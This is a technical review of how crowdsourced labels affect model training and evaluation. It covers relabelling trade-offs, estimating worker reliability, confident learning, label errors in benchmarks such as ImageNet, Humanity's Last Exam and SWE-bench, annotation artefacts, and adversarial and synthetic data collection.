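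Simulations showed the same pattern. With 500 labels, 50 features per example and workers with an accuracy of 0.75, logistic regression did best with one label per example, while decision trees did better with several. Deeper trees, which can divide the data more finely, gained more from relabelling than shallow ones. Extra features also make a linear model such as logistic regression more flexible, because each one adds a weight to adjust. The five datasets where relabelling had helped logistic regression were the five with at least 100 features.

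Relabelling improves label accuracy most when workers are moderately accurate. A majority vote of three workers raises an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.844, but raises 0.55 only to 0.575 and 0.95 to 0.993. In the simulations with trees, relabelling helped the final model most when worker accuracy was between about 0.65 and 0.75.

A larger budget favoured single labels. Using decision trees up to ten levels deep, Lin and colleagues found that relabelling led at first, but single labels overtook it at around 60,000 labels when *p* was 0.75. Such a tree can sort examples into at most 1,024 groups, so with 60,000 examples the average group has at least 58. The tree gives each group its most common label, which amounts to a majority vote among similar examples. When *p* was 0.55, single labels overtook relabelling at about 4,000 labels, because extra votes improve such poor labels so little that relabelling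 never led by much.

Differences in learners and prices explain most of the conflict with Sheng and colleagues. Sheng and colleagues trained trees, and in their clearest win for relabelling, an example cost three times as much as a label. When Lin and colleagues tried trees on their own 12 datasets, relabelling also tended to win, even when examples were free. But those trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so a developer using trees might do better to change the learner than to pay for repeat labels.

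The effect of budget is less settled. Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling compared better with labelling new examples as they spent more, but they included the cost of acquiring examples and their budgets were small. Examples can also run out. Ipeirotis and colleagues used up the mushroom dataset while buying one label per example, and after that they could only buy more labels for the same examples.

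### Neural networks

Neural networks need many examples, and in practice this seems to matter more than the need for relabelling that their extreme flexibility might suggest. In *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022) trained networks on three image collections and two text datasets, where the task was to find names or technical terms. They simulated workers with average accuracies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Single labels gave the best results in almost every case. Shimizu and Wakabayashi suggest that training works like a majority vote over similar examples.

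However, they compared one label per example only with 5, 20 and 50. For the same total number of labels, going from one to five per example removes 80% of the examples. They did not test two or three, where the trade-off might have been better.

Redundancy did less harm when workers were less reliable. For handwritten digits with workers at 0.3 and 60,000 labels, it made very little difference. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) also added noise to handwritten digits and found that relabeling old examples became increasingly important as the noise increased. Their interest came from poker, where the strength of a hand depends on cards not yet dealt. A single deal gives an unreliable label, but a computer can repeat the deal as many times as needed.

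When Shimizu and Wakabayashi used BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, for film reviews, the number of labels per review made little difference. A pretrained model can learn a task from relatively few examples, so having fewer examples in exchange for better labels hurts it less. Developers now start from such a model for most language tasks, so results for networks trained from scratch are a weaker guide than they once were.

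### Finding reliable workers with one label per item

Relabelling also shows which workers are reliable, while single labels seem not to. Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts from a majority vote, and when each item has only one label, that label is the majority, so every worker appears perfectly accurate.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, solved this by comparing workers with the model instead of with each other:

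1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Let the model predict the label of every training example.
3. Compare each worker's answers with these predictions, and estimate the worker's confusion matrix.
4. Use the matrices to calculate how probable each label is for each example, and train the model again with those probabilities as weights.

Two rounds of training were enough. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, each of 100 simulated workers had a 20% chance of being always right, and the others guessed. When each image got one label, each worker labelled about 500 images, and only about 28% of all labels were correct. If the first model gets half the images right, it will agree with a worker who is always right on about 250 images and with a guesser on about 50, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the method needs workers who each label many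 items, and a model that has not memorised its training labels, because a model that had memorised them would agree with every worker.

With the total number of labels fixed, this method did best when each image had one label. A version based on Dawid and Skene's loop improved as labels per image rose from one to five, because it needed repeated labels to judge the workers. One label per image also worked best on ImageNet with 1.2 million simulated labels.

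The test on real data used MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With a total of 35,000 labels, collecting one per photograph again worked best. With all the labels, about nine per photograph, the new method's advantage was small. It scored 0.451 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Dawid-Skene scored 0.447, majority vote 0.433, and training on the official answers 0.512.

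Khetan and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, labeling each example once is best if worker accuracy is at least 0.825. That figure comes from comparing upper bounds on the error, so the true threshold may differ. In their experiments, labeling each example once worked best even with much less accurate workers.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do the same job in a single round of training, for language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They give each worker *i* a reliability score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, and assume that the worker gives label *y* with probability

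$$P(y) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to that label and *K* is the number of possible labels. The second term represents guessing. Training adjusts the model and all the scores together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A worker's score rises when the model finds their label more likely than a guess would be, and falls when it finds it less likely.

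Suppose there are three possible labels, and a worker calls a comment toxic when the model gives "toxic" a probability of only 0.05. If the worker's score is 0.9, the two terms are 0.045 and 0.033. The model's term is 57% of the total, so the label has 57% of the effect on the model that it would have in ordinary training. If the score is 0.1, the terms are 0.005 and 0.3, and the effect drops to less than 2% because the method treats the label as a probable guess.

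Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets with real workers' labels. These are the accuracies for a model with 250 million parameters:

| Dataset | One label per item: ordinary training | One label per item: REALM | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
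| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

For personal attacks, REALM with one label per comment did better than Dawid-Skene with all the labels. For emotions there was almost no gain, as one would expect, because trained raters of similar quality did the labelling.

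The other three results probably overstate what an ordinary crowd would give. The researchers kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the gold answers, which made the good workers easier to identify.

The scores rank workers well but estimate their accuracy poorly. In a simulation with two possible answers, a worker with an accuracy of 0.9 got a score of 0.28. Each worker also has one score for all items, although someone may be good at spotting insults and bad at spotting sarcasm. Both methods score workers using a model trained on those workers' labels, so, like Dawid-Skene, they work poorly when most workers make the same mistake.

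### Why test data still need several labels

Lin and colleagues exempt test data from their advice because a test set needs accurate labels, but that need depends on what the test is for. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that if the aim is only to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to buy one label each for as many items as possible.

In the earlier example, two models are right on 90% and 92% of yes-or-no questions, and workers label correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the models give different answers to 10% of the questions and a developer can buy 5,000 labels. With one label for each of 5,000 questions, the better model's expected lead shrinks to 1.2 points, but the standard error is only about 0.45 points, so the better model scores higher more than 99% of the time. With five labels for each of 1,000 questions, the expected lead is 1.8 points, but the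 standard error is 1.0, so the better model scores higher only about 96% of the time.

Single labels are much less useful for evaluating a model. The 92% model would match only 75.2% of them. A developer who knows that worker accuracy is 0.8 can work backwards from 75.2% to 92%, but one who believes it is 0.85 will get 86%. To measure worker accuracy, the developer needs gold answers or several labels on at least some of the items.

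Single labels also make it hard to study a model's mistakes. When the 92%-accurate model disagrees with a single label, the model is right 74% of the time. With five labels per question, that falls to 41%, which is still high enough that someone should check the label before counting the disagreement as the model's mistake.

Dorner and Hardt's result is also about labels that are noisy versions of a right answer. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied tests on which people disagree. The Decoder reports that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons between models. If half of all readers find a comment toxic, one label cannot show that, however many other comments are in the test.

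## Finding and correcting wrong labels

The second half of premise 4 is that someone can correct the errors that remain. Checking every label again could cost as much as collecting them did, so developers often let a model choose which labels people check:

1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Flag the examples where the model's prediction conflicts with the label.
3. Ask people to review the flagged examples and correct or remove the wrong labels.
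4. Train the model again on the corrected data.

Models can help find wrong labels because training averages over many labels, so a model may be right about an example whose own label is wrong. Even a very simple check can work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the official key to a 28-question high-school exam.

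### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) flags labels using a separate confidence threshold for each class. The simpler method of flagging every label that differs from the model's most likely answer goes wrong when the model is more confident about some classes than others, as often happens when one class is rare.

The method starts with held-out predictions. Northcutt and colleagues typically split the data into four parts, trained a model on three and used it to predict the labels of the fourth. They repeated this for each part, so that every example's prediction came from a model that had not seen its label and could not have memorised it.

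The threshold for class *j* is the average probability that the model gives to *j* among the examples labelled *j*:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples with that label, and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the held-out probability that example *x* belongs to class *j*. Suppose workers have labelled ten comments, and the model gives these probabilities:

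| Given label | Model's probability that each comment is abusive |
|---|---|
| Abusive (4 comments) | 0.65, 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 |
| Harmless (6 comments) | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

The first row averages 0.40, which is the threshold for "abusive". The probabilities of "harmless" in the second row are 0.55, 0.70 and so on, and they average 0.80. A comment therefore counts as likely abusive if its probability of being abusive is at least 0.40, and as likely harmless if its probability of being harmless is at least 0.80. (An example that passes several thresholds goes to the class with the highest probability.) Counting the comments gives a table of given labels against likely ones:

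| Given label | Likely abusive | Likely harmless | Passes neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The method flags two comments, the one labelled "abusive" with a predicted probability of abuse of 0.05 and the one labelled "harmless" with 0.45. The model's most likely answer for the second is still "harmless", but 0.45 is higher than the average for comments that workers labelled abusive. Comparing each label with the model's most likely answer would have missed this comment and flagged the "abusive" one at 0.35 instead.

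The method estimates the total number of errors by assuming that the uncounted comments in each row split the same way as the counted ones. That gives 4 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/5, or about 2.5 wrong labels out of ten, though a real estimate would need far more than ten comments.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the errors depend only on the class and the model's probabilities are close enough to the ideal ones. Real models are less accurate than that. When the researchers deliberately gave wrong labels to 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10, the method caught 86% of the errors, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct.

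### Errors in ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item (or, for the two largest datasets, each item in a sample). They saw the given label and the model's suggestion in random order, and could choose either one, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

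| Test set | Labels flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

Across the ten sets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. At $7.20 an hour and five seconds an item, each judgment cost about a cent, so the ImageNet review cost about nine cents per confirmed error.

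Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and found that correcting these errors hardly changed the models' ranking on the whole benchmark.

Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking a great deal on the mislabelled images alone. Workers had agreed on a different label for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first of the 34 models with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. With the corrected labels, ResNet-18 got 82% of these images right and NASNet 66%.

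One explanation is that larger models are better at learning the patterns in people's mistakes. But the way the researchers selected the images may also have contributed. An image could enter this group only if the model ResNet-50 had suggested the label that workers then accepted. This favours models that make similar predictions, probably including the closely related ResNet-18.

The reversal had little effect on the overall ranking because these images made up only 2.9% of those with an agreed label. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 by 8.7 percentage points on them, but this reduced ResNet-50's lead on the whole test by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 overall if such images made up about 9% of the test. A company whose own test set is badly labelled could therefore choose the wrong model.

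Flagging also missed most of ImageNet's label problems. Experts reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged images, usually one of each per class, and found label problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged images were about eight times as common, so the method missed more than twice as many problems as it found. In total, nearly 20% of the labels had problems, although more than half of the problems in unflagged images were pictures that fit two labels.

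### Benchmarks written by experts

Expert-written tests have turned out to contain even more errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of very hard questions collected from specialists in many fields. Its reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, used human experts and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For example, one question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it is probably a solid, not a gas.

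Phan and colleagues then ran their own audits. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty, which accounts for much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure.

The exam's organisers probably made errors more common by accepting only questions that leading models got wrong. If a question's official answer is false, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with false official answers, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter leaves 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%.

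Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each one, several models tried it repeatedly, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which does not affect scores. The table shows how four models' scores changed on the text-only questions, first on the whole exam and then on those whose wording or answer had changed:

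| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

As with ImageNet, the revisions did not change the order of the seven models on the whole test, though DeepSeek's gap to the leader shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

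Some of these gains may be overstated. The experts used models' answers to help decide which questions to revise, and models also proposed some corrections, so a mistake shared by several models could have entered the new answers. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was typical.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests, which serve as the gold answer. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and removed those with serious problems.

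OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, a solution failed unless it included a function called `get_annotation`.

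That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 to be broken.

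OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the best score had reached 80.3%, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. Correcting the benchmark could therefore lower scores as well as raise them.

The first SWE-bench audit would have missed most errors of that kind, because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. *Beyond Accuracy* had the same limitation. If the models give the same wrong answer as the official one, they are marked correct, so nobody has a reason to check the question.

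### Does cleaning the training data help?

Cleaning helped a lot in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where Northcutt and colleagues removed the flagged images before training again:

| Wrong labels | Accuracy without cleaning | Accuracy after removing flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| 70% | 27.0% | 32.4% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, the method's error-finding rates imply that it removed about 8,600 wrong labels and 4,200 correct ones. That left about 37,000 of the 50,000 images, with fewer than 4% of their labels wrong. When 70% were wrong, the first model was presumably too inaccurate to identify the errors.

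But the researchers had made these errors depend only on an image's category, as their method assumes. Real workers' errors, like those in CIFAR-10N, are harder to find. Removing flagged images from ImageNet, whose errors occurred naturally, improved accuracy only moderately. When people checked 500 of the flagged training images, they found a problem with 58% of them.

If label noise is uniform, then by the inverse-square law, correcting every error in a dataset with 10% wrong labels helps roughly as much as collecting 56% more of the same noisy data.

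An experiment with Amazon reviews allows a more direct comparison. Northcutt and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether a review had given one, three or five stars. Fewer than 4% of the ratings were thought to be wrong, so the researchers made errors more common by including all the reviews that their methods had flagged. These are the accuracies after 20 passes through the training data:

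| Reviews before cleaning | Without cleaning | After removing flagged reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 86.3% | 89.8% |

Cleaning a set of 500,000 reviews raised accuracy by 4.7 points, even though it removed nearly half of them. Doubling the set instead raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Cleaning removed about 243,000 reviews from the original set and 246,000 from the doubled one, which suggests that the method flagged almost none of the added reviews.

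However, the comparison is biased towards cleaning, because the researchers had filled the data with reviews that their own methods would later remove. Cleaning a dataset with 4% errors would help much less. More data still added 2.3 points after cleaning, so a developer who can do both probably should.

### Choosing which labels to check

Removing a label is cheaper than correcting it but loses the example. A developer who can pay an expert for only a few corrections has to consider how much each would help. In *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning*, Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues proposed choosing the label whose correction is expected to improve the model most.

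In their example, one worker has labelled four items and is wrong 40% of the time, while another has labelled a fifth item and is wrong 1% of the time. The expert would almost certainly confirm the fifth label, even if the model is unsure about that item. The value of checking a label is roughly the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the improvement from correcting it. Correcting the fifth label would therefore have to help the model 40 times as much as correcting one of the others to be equally worth checking.

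Dolatshah and colleagues' method is close to Sheng and colleagues' approach, which combines uncertainty about the votes with the model's uncertainty, but it gets new labels from an expert instead of the same crowd. Dolatshah and colleagues report that it improved accuracy more than earlier methods did with the same number of corrections. However, it needs an estimate of each worker's accuracy, and retraining a model to test each possible correction can take a lot of computing.

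### When checking makes the labels worse

Flagging works poorly when the model has learned the workers' mistakes. In the earlier example, abusive jokes make up 5% of comments, and workers label them harmless 60% of the time. Suppose another 15% of comments are openly abusive, and workers label everything except the jokes correctly. A well-calibrated model will give each joke a 60% chance of being harmless.

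If a developer flags every label that differs from the model's most likely answer, the flagged comments will be the jokes that workers correctly labelled abusive. Deleting them would leave every remaining joke wrongly labelled harmless, raising the error rate among jokes from 60% to 100%. Confident learning does better here only because its thresholds, 0.93 for "abusive" and 0.99 for "harmless", would keep it from flagging any jokes. The error rate among jokes would stay at 60%.

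Correcting just over a sixth of the mislabelled jokes would make "abusive" the more common label for jokes. But to find them, someone has to review comments that the model has not flagged. A random sample of those comments would be enough, like the sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures that experts reviewed.

Automatic methods can also flag unusual examples whose labels are correct. In the ten test sets, these included an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. In the Amazon data, the method wrongly flagged sarcastic reviews, whose cheerful wording did not match their one-star ratings. A person can often see that such a label is right, but automatic removal discards the few examples from which a model could learn about cockpits or sarcasm.

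Human reviewers may accept a suggested label too readily. On the flagged ImageNet images that both groups reviewed, Mechanical Turk workers chose the model's suggestion 24.7% of the time and experts 17.7%. Experts more often said that neither label was right (10.6% versus 6.4%). Workers accepted the suggestion "scorpion" for one picture labelled "tick", but the animal was a camel spider.

This may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that experts may have known a better name than either of the two offered. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because experts also spent 67 seconds on each image while workers spent only 5, and nobody judged the images without seeing a suggestion. Whatever the cause, all five workers saw the same suggestion, so a majority vote offers little protection, and even some unanimous corrections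 were wrong.

For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had its engineers study and judge each flagged task before they saw the automated analysis. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, and the engineers still don't review tasks that the filter didn't flag.

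## Examples written by workers

When workers write the examples, they also decide what the data contain, and a model can learn something false from their choices even if every label is right. Relabelling and expert review don't solve this problem, because they correct labels and don't add missing examples. The problem matters less when workers label photographs or comments, because those items come from somewhere else.

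### Guessing the label from half the example

Kohli gave nine models the task of natural language inference, which is judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

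Workers asked to write a sentence that contradicts a caption can do it quickly by adding a "not". If they put a negation in 30% of the contradicting sentences and in 5% of the entailed and neutral ones, and the three kinds are equally common, a sentence with a negation is a contradiction 75% of the time, whatever the caption. Having five more workers check every pair would not change that figure if they confirmed every label.

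Such patterns are known as annotation artefacts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34% of the time on SNLI, but it scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 52% to 54%.

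Besides negations, the word "sleeping" often marked a contradiction, since it rules out almost anything else a person in a photograph might be doing. So did "cat", probably because many captions were about dogs. Implied sentences tended to be short and to use general words such as "animal", while neutral ones were longer and often added a reason or purpose. None of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of them, so banning a handful of words would not have solved the problem.

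The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI. It correctly labelled 93.4% of the pairs that the simple classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, but only 72.7% of the others. The 72.7% slightly understates the model's ability, because the harder pairs include some whose clues point to the wrong label. Deleting the easy pairs doesn't help much. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a pair is *not* a contradiction.

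### The habits of individual writers

A few people often write most of a dataset. In CommonsenseQA, a set of 11,096 multiple-choice questions, five of the 132 writers produced about 70% of the questions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn such writers' habits. They first trained the language model BERT with and without a code identifying who had written each example:

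| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Telling the model who wrote each example improved its results on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their text, especially in CommonsenseQA.

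Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by writers whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from five groups of new writers than on random test sets of the same size. These test sets were small, and some writers may simply have asked harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of the held-out questions by each of the five most productive writers into the training data, one writer at a time. On both question datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the questions were merely difficult.

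On MultiNLI the same step made almost no difference, probably because the dataset is much larger and depends less on a few people. But a classifier could still often guess MultiNLI's labels without the premise. Hiring more writers reduces the effect of each writer's own habits, but not of habits that most of them share.

### Copying the sample examples

Workers pick up some shared habits from the developer's instructions. SNLI's instructions included the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence it implies and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one, which it neither implies nor contradicts. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of the implied sentences workers wrote, and added purposes, like "to catch a stick", became typical of the neutral ones.

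In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found that workers repeated patterns from the instructions' examples in most of the 14 datasets they studied. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one pattern of a few words, and so did about 60% of the examples workers wrote. For one set of questions about how long events last, all three sample questions began with "how long", and 88% of the test questions contained the phrase.

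To test whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions with and without samples to look at. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the instructions included samples and in 38% when they did not. For a second task, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with samples and 8% without. The test used only ten students rather than a crowd, but the differences are large.

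On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model trained only on questions that followed the pattern in the instructions scored 86 on similar questions and 66 on the rest. Training on all the questions raised the second score to 73, and the gap between the two scores was generally smaller for larger models. The researchers suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples, which takes little extra effort. A longer fixed list may not be enough, since in several datasets whose instructions included many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' examples than in the instructions.

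### Writing to fool a model

Another approach is to pay workers for examples that a current model gets wrong. If the model relies on "not" as a sign of contradiction, workers have a reason to write sentences where that clue fails.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each worker a passage and a label, and asked for a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's answer after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked the sentences that fooled the model. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18% in the first round to 9% in the third.

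When Nie and colleagues replaced half of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples, the model's accuracy rose from 45% to 73% on first-round examples and from 27% to 42% on third-round examples. Its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed.

Artefacts remained, though. A model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 43% on the third round's test, where chance was 33%. The full model, which was also given the passage, scored 44%.

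These results don't show whether adversarial examples are better than ordinary ones for other uses, and the workers and passages also differed from those behind SNLI and MultiNLI. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either normally or with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. Both groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay.

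The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions. This table shows how often one of them, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions:

| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions from an earlier study | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
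| DROP (often needs arithmetic) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, a dataset collected in a similar way, but usually worsened results elsewhere. The researchers also trained BERT, which did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones.

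The bonus changed what people asked about. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that fooled BERT, presumably because BERT was good at dates. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore sees few examples of a common kind of question. Keeping the failed attempts restores some of those examples, which would explain why models trained on the random sample usually did better than models trained on the successful questions alone. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones also reduced the damage, so they are safer as a supplement than as a replacement.

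### Advice from linguists

Experts can also look for patterns while workers are still writing. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) split about 100 workers into three groups, who wrote sentence pairs over five weekly rounds. The first group worked as usual. For the second, linguists studied each round's data, banned the words that gave the labels away, and offered 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no important words with the premise. The third group had the same rules and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

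The linguists' rules made the labels harder to guess. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the first group's pairs, 82% on the second's and 84% on the third's. Guessing from the hypothesis alone was also less accurate in the second and third groups than in the first, but still better than chance.

However, Parrish and colleagues found no improvement when they trained models on the new data and tested them on MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI. The linguists' time and the bonuses raised the cost of each example by 31%, or 59% with the chatroom, which had no measurable benefit. The extra cost may be worth paying for a test set. The experiment gives little reason to pay it for training data, although each group wrote only 15,000 training examples.

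### Editing a model's drafts

People are generally good at judging whether a sentence follows from another, but under time pressure they write the same few kinds of sentence. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, therefore had GPT-3, an early large language model, write the examples and left the judging to workers:

1. They found MultiNLI pairs on which a model had kept changing its confidence during training, a sign that simple clues did not settle the answer.
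2. They gave GPT-3 groups of similar pairs and had it write new ones in the same pattern.
3. A filter kept the half of the new pairs on which the model's predictions had varied most.
4. Two workers labelled each pair and could revise or discard it.

Workers' labels mattered much more than their revisions, which changed only 3.5% of the 107,885 pairs in the final dataset. The researchers had started from equal numbers of pairs with each label, but workers judged only 15% of the new pairs to be contradictions, so GPT-3 had often failed to write the intended kind of pair.

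RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests when trained on WANLI than on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on words shared between the two sentences, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%. The researchers could not afford to test the steps separately, so the gain may come as much from the choice of difficult starting pairs as from GPT-3's writing.

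The examples GPT-3 wrote also contained clues to the label, such as the words "second" and "was". A classifier that saw only the hypotheses still scored 42%, compared with 50% for an equally large part of MultiNLI. Giving workers more freedom to revise the examples did not solve this, because Liu and colleagues found in early trials that workers who revised heavily often brought the old artefacts back.

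### How much human text is enough?

Models can now write whole training sets cheaply. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) measured how accuracy changes as model-written (synthetic) examples replace human ones. They used eight datasets for checking claims and answering questions, and kept the number of training examples fixed. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. In sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones gave reliably better results than including none.

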